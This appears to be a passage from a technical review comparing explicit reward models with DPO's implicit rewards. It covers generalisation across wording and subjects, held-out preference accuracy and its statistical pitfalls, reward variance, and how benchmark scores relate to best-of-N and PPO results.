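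Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in starting level to wording too, since unseen UltraFeedback pairs express similar content in different words. That is plausible, but the chat data alone are also consistent with slower learning in general. Each test set also had only 200 pairs, so a three-point gap, such as the one on French responses, could depend on which pairs they happened to sample.

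### When the subject changes

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward on chat but better on RewardBench's maths and code pairs. It was 74% accurate on maths and 83% on code, compared with 51% and 75% for the explicit reward. Both scored 59% on RewardMATH. After training on maths, the implicit reward again did better on code, by 74% to 60%, but neither reward reached 50% on any of the four chat tests.

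Razin and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and it may not hold in general. Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B rewards on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover maths and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83% and the implicit reward 72%. After training on Arena, the implicit reward scored 74% and the explicit reward 62%. Which reward does better on an unfamiliar subject therefore seems to depend on the training set, and perhaps on its size.

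Further tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ruled out two simple causes of the overall pattern. It persisted when the implicit reward had no reference policy, and when the explicit reward averaged the features across all tokens instead of using only those at the end. The pattern also held for a "generative" explicit reward, which scores a response by the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. Its accuracy under new wording was 66.6% after chat training and 91.8% after maths training, much closer to the standard explicit reward than to the implicit one. A model can therefore keep its output layer and still score reworded responses accurately, as long as the score doesn't come from the probabilities of the response's own words.

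Explicit reward models also scored higher on a newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO scored 55.4% on average, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models had different training data, which alone could produce such a gap.

### Recognising a cycle without finding one

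The token-level explanation competes with the simple-reward hypothesis, which Swamy and colleagues also use to explain why explicit rewards rank held-out pairs more accurately than implicit ones. Under their hypothesis, an implicit reward does worse because it has to learn to generate responses as well as judge them, and generating is more complicated.

Razin and colleagues proved that a model can rank responses correctly without being able to generate the correct ones. An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference policy, so a response can have a high reward and still be extremely unlikely. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer once in a million samples. If training doubles the probability of every correct answer and slightly lowers all the others, the implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but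 the policy still gives a correct answer only twice in a million samples.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds a valid one quickly in every large network. Each of their 1,000 training prompts described a network of ten points, with a valid cycle as the chosen response and an invalid route as the rejected one. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B.

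| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy on 200 test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit reward scored routes slightly more accurately than the explicit reward, even though its policy never produced a valid cycle. The policy had only one attempt at each of the 1,200 prompts, so its true success rate could have been as high as about one in 400, but even at that rate it was clearly not a competent generator.

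This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate good responses before it can recognise them, but not the claim that two-stage training produces better policies because rewards are easier to learn. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging responses and generating them may still matter for policies. In their own experiment, for example, direct fitting trained the model to judge cycles very accurately, but it still couldn't generate one.

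It is also unclear how many comparisons each reward needs. The proof shows that an implicit reward can rank well without generating, but not that training will find that reward from as few examples as an explicit one needs. The experiment used only one dataset size. The task also suits an implicit reward, because a route is valid if each step follows an existing link, and a score that adds up token by token can check each step in turn. The quality of an essay or a piece of advice is harder to judge one step at a time.

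The result is also consistent with the argument by Shi and colleagues that a policy has to encode future value. That argument is about a policy that reproduces the true margins, and so generates responses in the right proportions, whereas ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin.

### Training on prompts without preference labels

An explicit reward model can score responses to unlabelled prompts, so the policy can train on prompts closer to its intended use. An implicit reward can do the same, as in the iterative runs by Lin and colleagues, but offline DPO can train only on prompts with labelled pairs. How much the extra prompts help depends on how accurate the reward model is on them.

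*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO on five preference datasets, using Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model. Both methods used the same preference pairs and no prompts from elsewhere. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It did better in coding, safety and reasoning but 2.5 points worse in truthfulness.

One experiment changed the prompts that PPO trained on and measured accuracy on GSM, a set of school maths problems. The starting model solved 46%. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and 20,000 unlabelled prompts from GSM's training set, the best policy solved 62%. Most of this gain didn't depend on the maths prompts, since a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback had already raised accuracy to 58% using UltraFeedback's own prompts. That run used about three times as many prompts, so the four-point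 difference is only a rough estimate of what the maths prompts added.

New prompts worked poorly with smaller reward models. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, policies did worse on GSM when trained on maths prompts than when trained on UltraFeedback prompts. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this reward model generalised poorly to prompts unlike those in its training data. This fits the results of Razin and colleagues, whose explicit reward models had near-chance accuracy on one set of maths pairs after training on chat.

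Ivison and colleagues also tried to improve the policy on all tasks at once by mixing unlabelled maths and coding prompts with those from UltraFeedback, keeping the total at about 61,000 prompts. Each cell in the table gives GSM accuracy followed by the average over all benchmarks. The "mixed" reward models were trained on several preference datasets.

| Reward model | UltraFeedback prompts | With maths and coding prompts |
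|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 / 62.2 | 54.5 / 61.9 |
| 13B, mixed | 51.0 / 61.6 | 50.5 / 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 / 62.8 | 56.5 / 62.4 |
| 70B, mixed | 51.5 / 61.8 | 52.0 / 61.1 |

The overall average fell slightly in all four cases, and the effect on maths was inconsistent. Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback's prompts were already varied enough. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the mixed prompts lowered the overall average much more, from 65.8 to 58.9, and reduced the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

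When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts in their summarisation test, the win rate barely changed. The added prompts were of a kind the policy already had. New prompts seem to help mainly when they cover a task that the existing ones miss and the reward model can judge that task well. Those conditions are hard to meet with few comparisons. The reward models that struggled with maths prompts had learned from about 60,000 pairs or more, and one trained on a few hundred would probably be even less reliable outside the subject it was trained on.

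## What held-out preference accuracy does and does not show

Most comparisons of explicit and implicit rewards rely on held-out preference accuracy, and engineers also use it to choose settings. In a typical DPO search, they train a policy at each of several values of beta, save checkpoints along the way, and keep the checkpoint that ranks the most held-out pairs correctly. Measuring this accuracy requires no new responses and no judge, so it takes far less work than comparing the policies' outputs.

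Engineers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data, for fear of overfitting, but comparing scores can show that a second pass sometimes helps. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) varied the number of passes and kept the best-scoring model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data. Eight of the 18 models had trained for two passes.

Accuracy is less useful for choosing beta. Beta multiplies every implicit margin by the same positive number, so changing it after training doesn't change any rankings. During training, beta affects how far the policy moves from its reference, but accuracy doesn't measure that distance.

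### Splitting by prompt

Many datasets contain several responses to each prompt. Suppose annotators rank four responses to each prompt, which gives six pairs, and an engineer puts a random fifth of all pairs in the test set. In about 92% of test pairs, both responses will also appear in training pairs. If the training labels put response *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, a model that has memorised these three responses can rank *a* above *c* without learning anything that applies to another prompt. To prevent this, all pairs for a prompt and its near-copies have to go on the same side of the split.

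A leaky split may also distort the comparison between reward models and direct preference fitting. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend more on exact wording than explicit reward models do, and a test set full of training responses would hide that weakness.

Public benchmarks have a similar problem when they reuse prompts from the tests that researchers later run on the trained policy. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* are unreleased questions from real users, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations.

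### What a small test set can distinguish

If a reward ranks 70% of n test pairs correctly, the 95% interval is roughly ±1.96 · √(0.7 · 0.3 / n).

| Test pairs | 95% interval around 70% |
|---|---|
| 40 | ± 14 points |
| 200 | ± 6 points |
| 2,000 | ± 2 points |

The top row corresponds to holding out 40 of 200 labelled pairs. Five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models and tests each on a different fifth of the data, uses all 200 pairs for testing and narrows the interval to about 6 points. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If there are four pairs from each of 50 prompts, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the interval widens from 6 points to almost 9.

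Two rewards are easier to compare when tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. Suppose only the first reward is right on 9% of pairs, and only the second is right on 6%. The three-point difference has an interval of ±5.4 points with 200 pairs and ±1.7 with 2,000. The interval would exclude zero with about 640 pairs. A test with 200 pairs is therefore too small to establish a three-point gap, the average that Lin and colleagues found on unfamiliar data.

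Selecting the best of several settings by held-out accuracy biases that accuracy upward. If 20 unrelated settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, the best will score about 76% on 200 pairs by luck. The bias is smaller for neighbouring checkpoints because they resemble one another, but the selected model still needs a fresh test set.

Luo and colleagues give an example that uses log-loss instead of accuracy. The threshold they used for RW-DPO had a slightly lower validation loss than an alternative (0.615 against 0.617) but a higher loss on the test pairs (0.660 against 0.644). The two policies had almost identical win rates.

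### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels usually come from the same annotators as training labels and contain the same errors. If a share ε of them are randomly flipped, then

observed accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) · true accuracy

At a flip rate of 20%, a reward with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, one with a true accuracy of 85% scores 71%, and a perfect reward scores 80%. The first two rewards stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks from five points to three, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many pairs.

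Anyone who knows the flip rate can reverse the formula to correct the observed accuracy, but the correction also widens the confidence interval. For example, correcting an observed 74% on 200 pairs to 90% widens the interval from ±6 points to ±10.

Collecting three labels for each test pair and taking the majority would cut a flip rate of 20% to about 10%. If the flips are random, though, the same money is better spent on labeling more pairs once each. The expected gap in accuracy between two rewards, divided by its standard error, is about 30% larger with 600 pairs labeled once than with 200 pairs labeled three times.

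Biased labels are worse, because they can make a worse reward score higher than a better one. In the earlier example, the correct answer is the shorter one in half of all pairs, and annotators mislabel 60% of those. A perfect reward agrees with 40% of the labels in that half and all the labels in the other, so it scores 70%. A reward that always prefers the longer answer scores 80%, although its true accuracy is 50%. A larger test set would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

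### Three kinds of reward and best-of-N

On a large test set, accuracy can predict how useful a reward will be. In the summarisation runs by Swamy and colleagues, the scalar-head reward had the best validation score, followed by the token-sum reward without a reference policy and then DPO's implicit reward. All three were trained for one pass on about 93,000 pairs and validated on about 84,000, so the sampling error was a fraction of a point.

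They then used each reward to pick the best of N summaries, and GPT-4o judged the results. As N grew, the ranking of the rewards by win rate came to match their ranking by validation score exactly, for summaries from both the supervised fine-tuned policy and the offline DPO policy. Selecting the DPO policy's summaries with its own implicit reward improved on its usual output, though selecting with the scalar-head reward worked better.

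With only three kinds of reward, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The training settings also differed. The scalar-head reward had a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, ten times DPO's, and batches half the size, so it received twice as many updates. Swamy and colleagues had found that a low learning rate made DPO policies much better, but a rate that suits a policy may not give the most accurate reward. The result is good evidence that accuracy tracks best-of-N performance, but it is less conclusive about why the scalar-head reward was more accurate.

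### Correct rankings while both probabilities fall

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged and only selects among its responses. A DPO policy also generates responses, and its ranking accuracy can be a poor predictor of their quality.

In the earlier example with three possible responses, Policy B would count as correct on its pair. But it gave the chosen response only 2% of the time, down from 40% under the reference policy, and almost always gave the response that nobody had judged.

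If the held-out responses are sampled from the reference policy, their average log-ratio, log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is never positive, so some fall in probability is unavoidable. The average for chosen responses is half the average gap above this value, and the average for rejected ones is half the gap below it. With an average gap of 5 and a divergence of 4, the chosen responses average −1.5 and the rejected ones −6.5. Whenever the divergence exceeds half the gap, the chosen responses become less likely on average, even if every pair is ranked correctly.

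A fall therefore does not prove failure. In the summarisation runs by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first improved while it happened. The two averages are still worth recording separately, because the difference between them does not show the fall, and computing the accuracy already requires both.

In an extreme case, the Hamiltonian-cycle policy trained by Razin and colleagues ranked routes almost perfectly but never produced a valid one. Their theorem shows how little a policy has to change to rank well. An implicit reward can put every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.2, that limit is about 7.4.

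Some older results use "ranking accuracy" in another sense. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tested whether a policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, without dividing by the reference policy's probabilities. Most preference-tuned models of the time did so on fewer than 60% of pairs. Their implicit rewards may have been more accurate than this, because when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, training can correct the implicit reward's ranking and still leave the policy more likely to give that response.

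### Reward variance and slow training

Explicit reward models have a different problem, because the second stage may use the size of their scores as well as the order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which move probability towards responses that score above the policy's average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy gets little training signal, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

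The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward over the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Rescaling all the scores doesn't solve the problem if they differ mainly on responses that the policy almost never gives.

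An experiment with Pythia-2.8B tested this, using an existing reward model as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and the initial policy's responses, all labelled by the true reward. A sixth ranked responses exactly as the true reward did, but its scores were closer together. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
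|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, one trained reward model worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

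The negative correlation is due in large part to the squeezed reward, which nobody would train in practice, and Razin and colleagues say it need not hold for other sets of reward models. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, so we can't tell from those models alone which of the two mattered.

The last two columns show that, of the five trained models, the one that did best on the fixed dataset was the worst at ranking what the policy wrote. Reward models like this one tended to cause over-optimisation. Accuracy also mattered more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward model and sometimes fell.

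The theorem does not directly apply to online DPO with a reward model, which uses the scores only to pick the best and worst responses. Shrinking the gaps between scores without changing their order would leave its training pairs unchanged. Best-of-N also depends only on the ranking, and Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

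Benchmark studies have found the same contrast between selecting responses and training a policy. On most *RewardBench 2* questions, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores had a 0.87 correlation with the quality of the responses they chose. *RM-Bench* (2024) had earlier reported that reward models with higher benchmark scores also gave better best-of-N results in coding and maths.

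PPO was much less sensitive to reward model accuracy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose average score on nine tasks was 54.1. DPO on the same preference data as their own reward models scored 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, a range of almost 19 points, all gave PPO policies that scored close to the DPO policy. The best PPO policy beat DPO, but they reported the best checkpoint from a range of settings for PPO, which gives PPO some advantage.

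Some of the most accurate reward models gave bad results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had started from different models, or when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the gap. Reward models that start from the policy's checkpoint, like those of Swamy and colleagues, avoid the mismatch in starting models.

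The link is even weaker for individual preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three personalised benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the models' performance in best-of-N sampling and PPO. Its own benchmark had the highest rank correlations, but they were only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for the other two benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14.

A lead of a few points in held-out accuracy, such as the one Shi and colleagues found for explicit rewards on small datasets, is a reason to expect better best-of-N selection. It is a much weaker reason to expect PPO to produce a better policy.

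### What else to measure

The most direct check on a policy is its win rate on prompts not used at any stage of training. Win rate and accuracy can rank methods differently. In the Qwen runs with 30% of labels flipped, RW-DPO ranked clean pairs slightly less accurately than DPO but had a far higher win rate. Win rates need large samples too. With 600 prompts, the number Swamy and colleagues used, a win rate near 50% has an interval of ±4 points. If the judge favours long responses, the win rate also needs a length correction.

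Calibration shows whether the size of a margin can be trusted. A reward is calibrated if, among pairs to which it gives an 80% probability, the label agrees about 80% of the time. Suppose two rewards rank 80% of pairs correctly, but every margin is 1.39 for the first, which is calibrated, and 6 for the second, which is overconfident. Their held-out losses are 0.50 and 1.20. Overconfidence has a larger effect in the second stage, which divides margins by beta. With beta at 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds between two responses by about a million under the first reward and by about 10²⁶ under the second. Dividing all the rewards by a constant fitted on held-out pairs corrects the overconfidence without changing any ranking, and has the same effect on the ideal policy as raising beta.

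The "Ties" questions in *RewardBench 2* test a related property using prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training may push the policy towards one right answer more strongly than it pushes it away from wrong ones.

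Estimating the KL divergence from the reference policy requires no labels, only samples from the trained policy and their log-probabilities under both models. Plotting win rate against this divergence, as Tang and colleagues did, helps distinguish a policy that has improved with little divergence from one that has simply moved further from the reference. The divergence can also reveal drift that doesn't show up in the preference pairs, such as policy B's shift towards the unjudged response.
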